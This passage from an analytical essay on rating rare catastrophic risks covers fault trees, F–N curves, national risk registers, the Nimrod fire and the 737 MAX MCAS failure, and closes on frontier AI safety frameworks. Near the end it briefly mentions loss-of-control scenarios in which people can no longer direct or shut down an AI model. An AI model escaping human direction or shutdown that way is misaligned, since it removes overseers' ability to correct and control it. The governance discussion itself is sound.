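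But they have no argument for a higher figure either. Retraction rates and drug charts show how often people make mistakes, not how often a mistake conceals a disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound for the earlier collider was less than one in a trillion per year, far below the flawed one. The formula is right, but when a disaster is unprecedented, people who disagreed about its probability will mostly still disagree about P(*X* | not *A*), which is roughly the probability a person would have given the disaster without reading the safety report.

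Extra uncertainty is as likely to lower a middling probability estimate as to raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. To the objection that the method forbids everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless, Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong. Someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should still raise their estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

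One practical safeguard is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others. The CERN analysis uses three: black holes should evaporate, stable ones should be unable to lose their electric charge, and dangerous ones would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

### What a clean record can and cannot repair

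Aircraft designs are easier to study than colliders, because regulators have certified many of them and some later turned out to be unsafe. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models really do have an accident rate of at most one in ten million flights, but the other 10% have a rate of one in 100. A passenger on a newly certified model would then face an accident risk of about one in 1,000 per flight.

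Safe operation soon reduces this figure if the possible mistake in the analysis is huge, but much more slowly if it is moderate. A model with a one-in-100 accident rate has almost no chance of completing 1,000 flights safely, so after 1,000 safe flights the estimated risk falls to about one in seven million. But if the bad models crash once in 10,000 flights, most of them will also complete their first 1,000 safely, and the estimated risk falls only from 10 in a million to about nine in a million.

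Backup arguments are valuable because the main analysis may be wrong. An engineer who can say before the first flight that the failure rate would even then be no worse than one in 10,000 has limited the damage a flaw in the analysis can do. Strigini notes that regulators like to see backup arguments, although they would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

### Hazards rated one at a time

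Splitting an accident into several entries can lower its rating even in the chemical plant's grid with tenfold steps. A leak from the solvent pipes could start a $30 million fire, and the engineers expect one such fire every 50 years. That puts the fire in row 4 and column 4, which is red. If they list ten sections of pipe separately, the expected rate for each is one fire every 500 years. All ten entries then fall in row 3 and are rated yellow, although the total expected loss is still $600,000 a year.

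The engineers may have a good reason to split the entry, since one section may need a new valve and another a new seal. The Ministry of Defence says no single level of detail is correct for the list.

The risks from rare hazards also add up. If a plant has 100 independent hazards and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰, or about one in 1,000. Over 30 years, it is about 3%. If the hazards share a cause, such as an earthquake, the chance of at least one accident is lower, but several may happen at once.

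The transport aircraft's log of 200 hazards has 14 that are Catastrophic and Improbable, each rated MEDIUM. If each has nearly a one-in-a-million chance of occurring over the aircraft's life, the chance that at least one occurs is about 14 in a million. A single entry for "loss of the aircraft from any of these causes" would therefore be Remote and rated HIGH. The Program Executive Officer could not accept that combined risk, despite having the authority to accept each of the 14 separately.

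### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts can also use probabilistic risk assessment to add up the risks properly and break a rare accident into parts common enough to measure. This method calculates the probability of an accident from models of the event sequences that lead to it. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. If several causes must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

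Suppose a driver tries to pump too much solvent into a storage tank once every ten years. An alarm should make the operator stop the pump, but this fails one time in 100. A valve should then close automatically, which also fails one time in 100. One spill in ten catches fire. The frequency of fires is

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 per year.

The company could never confirm this by waiting for fires. But by the rule of three, 300 tests of the valve without a failure would support the figure of one in 100.

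The weak point in this estimate is multiplying the failure rates, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the valve's 1% failure rate consists of 0.6% for a stuck valve and 0.4% for a dead level sensor, and the alarm's 1% includes the same 0.4% for a dead sensor. If the two safeguards have separate sensors, both fail together one time in 10,000. If they share a sensor, both fail about 0.4% of the time, and the expected frequency of a fire rises from once in a million years to once in 25,000. An analyst relying on a diagram that wrongly showed two sensors would underestimate that frequency by a factor of 40.

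This problem is worse for software, because a backup computer running the same program has the same bugs. One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions and use the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, a system that does one run per second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

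Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether they failed independently. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate will tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs.

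At very low failure rates, testing cannot detect the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. A team that tested for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If it then assumed the versions fail independently, it would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Fault and event trees need test data for the parts, a complete list of the sequences that lead to the accident, and evidence about what the parts have in common. The list has to be complete because nobody can calculate the probability of a sequence they haven't thought of. The trees work well for valves and alarms but are much less reliable for software.

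### Curves of frequency against deaths

The results for a whole site can go on one graph, often called an F–N curve. For each number of deaths *N*, it shows how often accidents kill *N* or more people. It is a loss exceedance curve with deaths in place of money and yearly frequency in place of probability. Both axes are normally logarithmic, and a regulator or company can draw a limit line across the graph.

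Suppose the limit is once in 100 years for accidents that kill at least one person, and becomes ten times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths. Accidents that kill 50 or more may then happen at most once in 5,000 years. A site has 100 hazards, each expected to kill 50 people once in 100,000 years. The frequency for each hazard is a twentieth of the limit, but together they cause such an accident once in 1,000 years, which is five times the limit. Splitting a hazard into ten doesn't help the site pass, because the analyst adds the parts together before comparing the total with the limit.

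To set the line's slope, people also have to state how much they dislike large accidents. If the limit became 100 times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths, it would be once in 250,000 years for 50 deaths, and even one of the site's hazards would exceed it. Accident data cannot show which slope is right, however much is collected.

An F–N curve needs a frequency for every size of accident. Analysts usually get these frequencies from fault and event trees, so any mistakes in the trees carry over to the curve. The data are thinnest for the worst accidents, at the right-hand end, but a smooth curve doesn't show this, and neither does a dot in a matrix.

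### Independent safeguards

A company can also avoid relying on the estimate by requiring at least two independent safeguards against every catastrophic outcome, however unlikely it seems. Engineers then don't have to settle whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and a manager can't remove a safeguard by producing a lower estimate.

This rule requires a severity rating and a way to check that the safeguards are independent. The storage tank with the shared sensor would appear to comply, so somebody has to trace what each safeguard depends on. A team could also avoid the rule by rating a death as a severe injury. Some parts are also hard to duplicate. A designer could add a second beam to the wing, or schedule inspections that should find a crack before it spreads, but both precautions could be based on the same wrong figure for the metal's strength.

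The rule also leaves out cost. In *Catastrophe risk engineering*, Woo gives the example of fire protection for road tankers carrying liquefied petroleum gas, which could prevent a rare but devastating explosion at a cost of perhaps €10 million for each life saved. Woo, who served on the panel of a British government review of such risks, wants officials to compare that cost with what the money could achieve elsewhere, and they need numbers to do so.

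For the storage tank, fault and event trees are the better tool, because the plant can test most of the parts and the calculation shows how much a second sensor would reduce the risk. For the wing crack, the safeguard rule is probably safer, since it depends least on a figure that nobody can check. The F–N curve is for judging whether the site as a whole is safe enough.

### Losses that nobody recovers from

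Even with a perfect estimate of a risk, people could still disagree about what to do. In *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, Mamuji and Etkin (2019) imagine a community that faces two risks. One costs it 1% of its assets every year. The other strikes on average once in 100 years and destroys all its assets, so the expected annual loss is the same. The community can live with the first risk indefinitely but may never recover from the second, so Mamuji and Etkin call treating the two as equal a "false equivalence".

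A defender of expected loss can reply that the example leaves out part of the loss. A town that loses all its buildings also loses the residents and businesses that would have paid to rebuild them. Once the analyst counts these, the second risk has the larger expected loss and the measure works again. Ord and colleagues take a similar view of the colliders, where the loss from destroying the Earth includes all future generations. They also avoid part of the dispute by treating expected loss as a minimum, reasoning that a risk-averse person would consider the danger at least that bad.

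I think the reply is correct but not much use to someone with a spreadsheet, because the ranking then depends on the value they assign to the loss of the town. With any finite value, the risk becomes negligible once the probability is low enough, as in Cox's bottom row, but an infinite value makes even the tiniest probability outweigh everything else. This leads to the objection called Pascal's mugging, in which anyone can demand anything by threatening a big enough disaster.

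*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a small probability is enough to justify concern when the possible harm is enormous. It answers the objection above by saying that in its main case, artificial intelligence, the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That may be a fair answer for artificial intelligence, but it leaves open what to do about probabilities that really are tiny.

A simpler solution is to set a separate limit on the probability of any loss the organisation could not survive, and to use expected loss for everything else. The chemical company did this when it set a limit of 0.1% a year for losses above $100 million. This way it doesn't have to decide how many broken compressors are as bad as bankruptcy, but it still has to estimate the probability of such a large loss, with all the problems described above.

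### Rare events in government plans

Governments face these problems on the largest scale, because they have to rank earthquakes, pandemics and nuclear accidents alongside ordinary floods. Mamuji and Etkin examined the hazard plans of US states and Canadian provinces and territories, along with nine risk registers from other countries and regions. For each plan that gave numbers, they recorded the rarest likelihood category, which they classified by its upper end. Counting the entries in their table gives:

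| Upper end of the rarest category, per year | US states | Other governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.001% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 13 | 3 |
| 1% to 10% | 16 | 0 |
| Above 10% | 5 | 0 |

In 21 of the 37 states, the rarest category therefore extends above 1% a year. In Kansas it covers everything up to 10% a year, so a flood expected every 15 years gets the same likelihood score as an earthquake expected every 5,000. Kansas then adds up weighted scores, giving probability a weight of 0.45 and severity a weight of 0.30. If both scores run from 1 to 4, moving from the rarest category to the most frequent adds 1.35 points, while moving from the mildest to the most severe adds 0.90.

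Adding probability and severity scores is correct when both are logarithms, but nothing suggests that the Kansas weights came from logarithms. Mamuji and Etkin object to ever adding the two, because an event with no consequences could still get a high score, but that objection is too broad.

Ohio scores its hazards from 1 to 5, but an event with "little to no probability in next 100 years" can score at most 2. A nuclear accident that destroyed the state would therefore rank below coastal flooding. Mamuji and Etkin consider this a serious fault, but the cap is defensible for anyone who ranks by expected loss, since Cox's conditions also rule out a top rating in a bottom row that reaches down to zero probability. The main problem is that one row covers both a once-in-200-years accident and one that will probably never happen. More rows would fix much of that, and a separate rule for irrecoverable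 losses would fix the rest.

A survey of emergency plans concludes that planners systematically underestimate risk. Its evidence supports a narrower claim, that many plans could not properly represent a rare catastrophe if someone entered one. The survey did not compare the plans with actual losses or spending. It found better practice in the Netherlands, which had categories for very rare events, showed error bars and tested how much its results changed under different assumptions.

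### The UK National Risk Register

The UK National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment. In the survey, it did well on rare events, with a lowest category of 0.001% to 0.01% a year. The later design that Sutherland and colleagues copied for their flood experiments is coarser. Its lowest level includes everything below 0.2%, so a one-in-1,000 event shares the level with a one-in-a-million event. Even if the 0.2% covers five years, it is about 0.04% a year, still above the earlier 0.01%.

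Each entry describes a "reasonable worst case", a demanding version of the event that remains after officials exclude "highly implausible scenarios". The worst versions therefore don't appear on the matrix. The chosen scenario gives hospitals and local councils something definite to prepare for, but it also determines both the impact and the likelihood. If officials choose a milder pandemic, the dot moves towards lower impact and higher likelihood, though the danger from pandemics is the same.

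Later events can also prove a judgement of "highly implausible" wrong. Woo compares natural hazard records to Olympic records, because both are eventually broken. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, a government reassessment raised the highest wave expected on parts of the coast to between two and four times the 2003 figures. A sea wall built there for the reasonable worst case of 2003 would have been too low.

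Official inquiries have made related criticisms. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning called the government's approach centralised and opaque. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, in 2024, that planners had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and recommended that they assess a wider range. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) has a chapter on interconnected risks, including dependencies between sectors. A matrix with one dot per risk cannot show these connections.

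The UK government now reassesses the risks in the register more regularly, and its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to follow that process. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, has seven new risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, and cyber attacks on water infrastructure. The government removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the country now depends on them less.

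Some proposed entries have no history from which to estimate a likelihood. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge. He said the government kept its scenarios under review but did not commit to adding a loss-of-control scenario.

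The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool and not a prediction, which is a reasonable defence of rough likelihoods when the aim is to prepare a response. A hospital estimating how many beds a pandemic would fill needs to know how severe the scenario is, and its plan is the same whether the chance is 1% or 3%. The defence is weaker when a minister has to decide how much to spend on preventing something that has never happened. That decision depends heavily on whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and the register gives both the same level.

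## Two aircraft accidents and the hazard ratings behind them

Accident inquiries are one of the few places where outsiders can see the evidence behind a hazard rating. Engineers working on the RAF's Nimrod had identified the risk of a fatal fire before anyone died, but rated it too unlikely to need more work. The Boeing 737 MAX's engineers had also listed a malfunction as a hazard before the deaths, but they judged it too mild to require a second sensor.

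### The Nimrod fire

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that entered service in about 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he sums up the cause as leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe.

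The pipe was a duct that carried hot air from the engines through a dry bay, a compartment that is next to a fuel tank but should contain no fuel itself. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave agreed with the RAF's board of inquiry about the duct, and that new evidence pointed to an overflow as the source of the fuel. The danger built up in stages as designers fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a branch in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

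In the early 2000s, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, a written argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough to operate. Its hazard log listed a fire at this duct as Hazard H73. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable".

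Army Technology reports that the leader of that team, George Baber, told the inquest the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. A BBC report copied into a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004. A catastrophic fire rated Improbable is in the same cell as the imaginary transport aircraft's wing crack.

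The "improbable" rating was based on very little evidence. To estimate how often such a fire would happen, the team needed to know how often fuel leaked and how often the ducts failed. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the chapter on organisational causes, criticises management for not monitoring trends in leaks and not analysing past duct failures. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

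By the rule of three, even 400,000 flight hours without such a fire (a round number chosen for illustration) would support only the claim that the rate was below one in 133,000 hours. The early years are also weak evidence about fuel overflowing during air-to-air refuelling, because the permanent equipment for it came later. In November 2004, three months after the meeting, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, but the fleet kept flying with the hazard in place.

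### Whether another method would have saved XV230

A better procedure might have prevented the loss, because the severity-first rule would have sent H73 to detailed analysis however improbable the fire seemed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident, so the necessary facts were apparently available.

To estimate the probability of a fire numerically, an analyst would have had to ask for records of how often fuel leaked into the bay, which choosing "improbable" from a list does not require. Suppose, using invented figures, that the analyst thinks fuel gets into the bay once in 2,000 flights, reaches a bare section of hot duct one time in 100, and then ignites one time in ten. That gives one fire in two million flights. If leaks are in fact ten times as common and the bare section is ten times as easy to reach, the rate is one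 fire in 20,000 flights.

The other reading is that the method hardly mattered, because the log already contained a warning. H73 was marked "Open" and "Unclassified", so the ministry's team could see that nobody had finished assessing it. The team could have done that work but gave the hazard a rating instead. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, a search through old documents for proof that the aircraft was safe. People who are looking for that proof can choose reassuring numbers for a fault tree as easily as they can choose a reassuring category in a risk matrix.

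They were also short of time and supervision. In 1998 an RAF review team had warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and too few serviceable aircraft for its workload. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Over the following years, the organisation responsible for the fleet had to cut its output costs by 20%, and the ministry removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. Baber said he then felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, but did not accept them as an excuse.

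The second reading is more convincing about the grid. Tenfold rows or colours that satisfy Cox's conditions would not have helped a team that had no leak rate to enter. The case for using numbers is stronger, but only if someone outside the team had rejected any number without data behind it. The most useful change might have been a rule against rating a catastrophic hazard as tolerable before it had been assessed.

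### Severity classes and their permitted probabilities

The rules for certifying large civil aircraft use severity and likelihood differently from a military hazard log. The manufacturer first decides how bad a failure would be, and the severity class then sets the highest probability the design may have. The table gives the usual limits in American and European guidance, as averages per flight hour:

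| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | May be above 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or a heavier workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

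This scheme is a risk matrix reduced to the border between acceptable and unacceptable. It avoids several faults of the ordinary grid because its limits are numbers with a unit, and the worst class has its own limit instead of sharing a vague bottom row. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This rule gives some protection given that testing cannot confirm a probability of one in a billion.

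But the scheme depends heavily on the choice of class. Each step up in severity makes the limit on the failure rate 100 times stricter. If a manufacturer classes a catastrophic failure as Major, the scheme allows a failure rate 10,000 times higher than it should, and the ban on single failures no longer applies.

### How Boeing classed an MCAS malfunction

Boeing made this kind of mistake with the 737 MAX, a version of its 737 with larger engines. The engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. If the pilots corrected this with the switches on their control wheels and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds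 later.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on each aircraft gave a false high reading. The false reading was about 20 degrees above the other sensor's on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees above on the Ethiopian one. MCAS, an automatic flight control function, then pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times in six minutes on the Lion Air flight.

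Boeing had analysed the hazard of MCAS operating without cause and moving the stabiliser as far as it could, and classed it as Major in normal flight. Boeing expected pilots to notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the extra force on the controls. It expected them to pull the nose back up and, if the stabiliser kept moving, to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. On those assumptions, the malfunction would give the crew some extra work.

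Boeing tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it to move. On the real aircraft, a false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the test pilots, who faced one clear problem, the crews on the accident flights had to work out which of several simultaneous problems mattered.

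In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. The company repeated the pilot assessments in a motion simulator and left the hazard class unchanged.

Three crews faced the failure, including the one that landed the Lion Air aircraft safely on its previous flight. The NTSB found that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, and then had to switch it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew also appears to have switched it off, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. Power to the trim seems to have come back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

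### What the Major class allowed

Because the hazard was classed as Major, Boeing had to show only that MCAS met the requirements for that class. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, which was allowed because a single failure with only a Major effect is acceptable if it is rare enough. According to Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing also did not have to examine the malfunction with a fault tree or a detailed analysis of failure modes, which were compulsory only for Hazardous and Catastrophic failures.

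A Hazardous class would have required the false activation to happen less than once in ten million hours. That rate is hard to achieve with one small vane on the outside of an aircraft, where a bird or ground crew can hit it. A Catastrophic class would have ruled out the single sensor. FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review of the aircraft, lists the single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by MCAS's repeated commands and then how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and would have detected a difference of 20 degrees between them.

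Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a specialist blog post, asks why Boeing did not class the malfunction as Hazardous even though repeated activations could keep moving the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, gives part of the answer. It found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents it submitted for certification.

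The assumptions about pilots were consistent with the regulator's rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models. The NTSB made its recommendations partly because the same process was still in use for other aircraft.

### Whether a number would have changed the decision

The error was in judging the effect of the malfunction, and redrawing the grid would not have fixed it. The certification table has wide logarithmic steps, numerical limits and a special rule for catastrophes, and it worked as intended for the hazard class that Boeing assigned.

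A different convention for severity might have caught it. MIL-STD-882C would have had analysts rate the worst credible outcome of an MCAS malfunction, which was a crash, because some crews will respond badly to almost any emergency. But the same is true of an engine failure on take-off, and if every failure that a crew could mishandle were rated Catastrophic, the class would be close to useless. Certification has to assume some competence from pilots, and the question is how much.

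A number would have brought that question into the open. Suppose false activation happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a Major failure. The accident rate is then this figure multiplied by the share of crews that fail to recover:

| Crews that fail to recover | Accidents per flight hour | Compared with the Catastrophic limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | Meets it |
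| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times too high |
| 2 in 3, as in the three real cases | 1 in 150,000 | About 6,700 times too high |

Three cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and an activation that a crew handled without trouble might have attracted less attention. But the table shows that if the malfunction was treated as Major, at least 9,999 crews in 10,000 would have to recover to keep crashes to one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, Boeing would have needed 30,000 simulator sessions without a failed recovery to support that figure. An engineer who saw this requirement written down would probably have preferred to connect the second sensor.

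However, Boeing would have taken its estimate of pilot error from the same simulator tests, which left out the alerts. If every test pilot recovered, the analyst could have entered a tiny failure rate and reached the same conclusion. Leaving out the alerts was an error in identifying the failure's effects, and later calculations cannot reveal it. The NTSB therefore recommended that the safety assessments account for all the alerts a crew might face.

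The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash is also direct evidence that a numerical risk estimate may not be enough to prevent another crash. On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the accident, the FAA estimated in a quantitative risk assessment that without a fix to MCAS, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The assessment was later shown on a slide at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind crews of the runaway stabiliser procedure, and Boeing was working on new software. The aircraft kept flying, and the Ethiopian crash followed three months later.

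A forecast of 15 crashes is a strong reason to finish the software, so the estimate had some use. But the officials still had to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime, and they again relied on pilots to follow the procedure. A limit agreed in advance, above which the fleet must stop flying, would have left them less room to do so.

### The 2024 rule

In August 2024, the FAA issued a new system safety rule for large aircraft. The previous regulation set only two levels, "extremely improbable" for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing and "improbable" for less serious ones. The new rule has separate requirements for Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic failures, in line with the table and with existing European rules. It also explicitly requires that no single failure result in a catastrophe.

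The main addition covers hidden faults, such as a backup valve that has jammed unnoticed. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding another safeguard is impractical, that the hidden fault has a probability of at most one in 1,000, and that the remaining failure is Remote. A manufacturer can therefore no longer reach a probability of one in a billion by claiming that one part almost never fails and leaving the other unchecked.

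These fixes are sensible, but they alone would not have changed the MCAS decision. Boeing already used the separate classes, and it had concluded that an MCAS failure would not be catastrophic, so the ban on single failures did not apply.

### The ratings that nobody investigates

Both cases come from inquiries, which are held after accidents. If a team rates a leaking duct as HIGH and replaces it before it causes a fire, there is no inquiry. Nobody can therefore work out from inquiry reports how often ratings are wrong.

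A hazard rating can be correct even if the hazard later kills someone. If 1,000 hazards each have a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone, about one of them will, and investigators will find that it was rated as unlikely. The inquiries into the Nimrod and 737 MAX accidents did find faults in the ratings. Data was missing from the Nimrod rating, and the 737 MAX rating relied on an unrealistic test. But investigators might find the same faults in the hazard logs of aircraft that never crashed.

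Boeing's assumptions about how pilots respond to failures lay behind hazard ratings on all its models, and most of those ratings have not led to anything like the MCAS accidents. Perhaps pilots usually do respond as Boeing expects, or perhaps few other failures produce so many alerts at once. To find out, researchers would have to test a sample of those ratings, including some for failures that have never happened in flight, in a simulator that reproduces every alert each failure would trigger.

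## Ratings of severity and likelihood in frontier AI

Aircraft manufacturers rate how bad a failure would be to determine how unlikely it has to be. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) usually rate what a model can do to determine which safeguards it needs, normally without saying how unlikely a disaster has to be.

Developers publish these rules in safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity times probability. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

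The scores warrant some caution because the criteria follow a framework whose lead author also worked on the assessment, and because the scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they do. Some documents have also changed, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has had a new version since February 2026. But the finding about probability hardly depends on the scoring, because a reader can check whether a document contains a tolerated probability.

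### Grids, thresholds and words

Two of the twelve companies use something close to a risk matrix. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from Low to Very High. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows a matrix but doesn't require one. Developers can follow the code voluntarily to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under the code, a company may express a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). One of the code's examples pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, which has the problems of verbal categories. Another pairs a percentage range with a range of damage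 in euros, which could work like the chemical plant's grid with tenfold steps.

The code also requires thresholds for accepting a risk, with a safety margin for testing errors, safeguard failures and later improvements to the model. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out. They also point out that most AI risk management standards were written for narrower systems.

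The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a two-by-two grid that replaces likelihood with urgency. A risk is urgent if harm is already frequent, spreads quickly or leaves little time to intervene. Urgent risks with severe, irreversible consequences call for safeguards before deployment, while slower ones with widespread consequences call for long-term monitoring. The grid has no numerical limits, so two people could easily disagree about the urgency of a disaster that has never happened but might leave little time to intervene.

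These are the main approaches:

| Developer or body | What it rates | How it treats likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Risks from the most advanced models | Words or numbers, in a matrix or another format |
| OpenAI | Capabilities (High and Critical, or Tiers 1 to 3) | Considers it when judging safeguards, without a stated limit |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities (Critical Capability Levels) | Refers to "heightened risk" without defining it |
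| Meta | Whether a model enables listed catastrophes | States no tolerated probability |
| Cohere | Harms | Words from Low to Very High |
| NVIDIA | Hazards | One of three factors in a score |
| World Internet Conference | Risk situations | Uses urgency instead |

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

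A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the EU code and a Californian law. It has three tiers for each of three risks: biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The upper two tiers for biology and cybersecurity closely follow the wording of High and Critical. The loss-of-control tiers are still mostly exploratory, and harmful manipulation has no tiers yet.

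OpenAI returns to likelihood at the next step, when it decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for all the risks except manipulation, and considers both in this decision. However, it gives no maximum probability, so outsiders can see which capability triggers the safeguards but can't tell how well the safeguards have to work.

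The thresholds are also partly a matter of judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. The threshold requires a model to automate attacks, but a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything.

OpenAI's rule is to treat a model as over the threshold if it cannot rule this out. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Under the Preparedness Framework, whether a model is released depends on the safeguards, even if a Critical rating is confirmed.

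This is the opposite of what happened with the 737 MAX, where Boeing rated a fatal malfunction as mild on the basis of doubtful assumptions. But nobody can rule out a capability completely, so someone at OpenAI has to decide how much doubt is enough to justify restrictions. The method for setting weather warnings would make that decision explicit. If missing a Critical model is 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the company should impose the restrictions once the probability of Critical capability reaches 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

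### When severity is infinite

Existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is the hardest case for any of these schemes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing such a catastrophe, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment would appear to be infinite.

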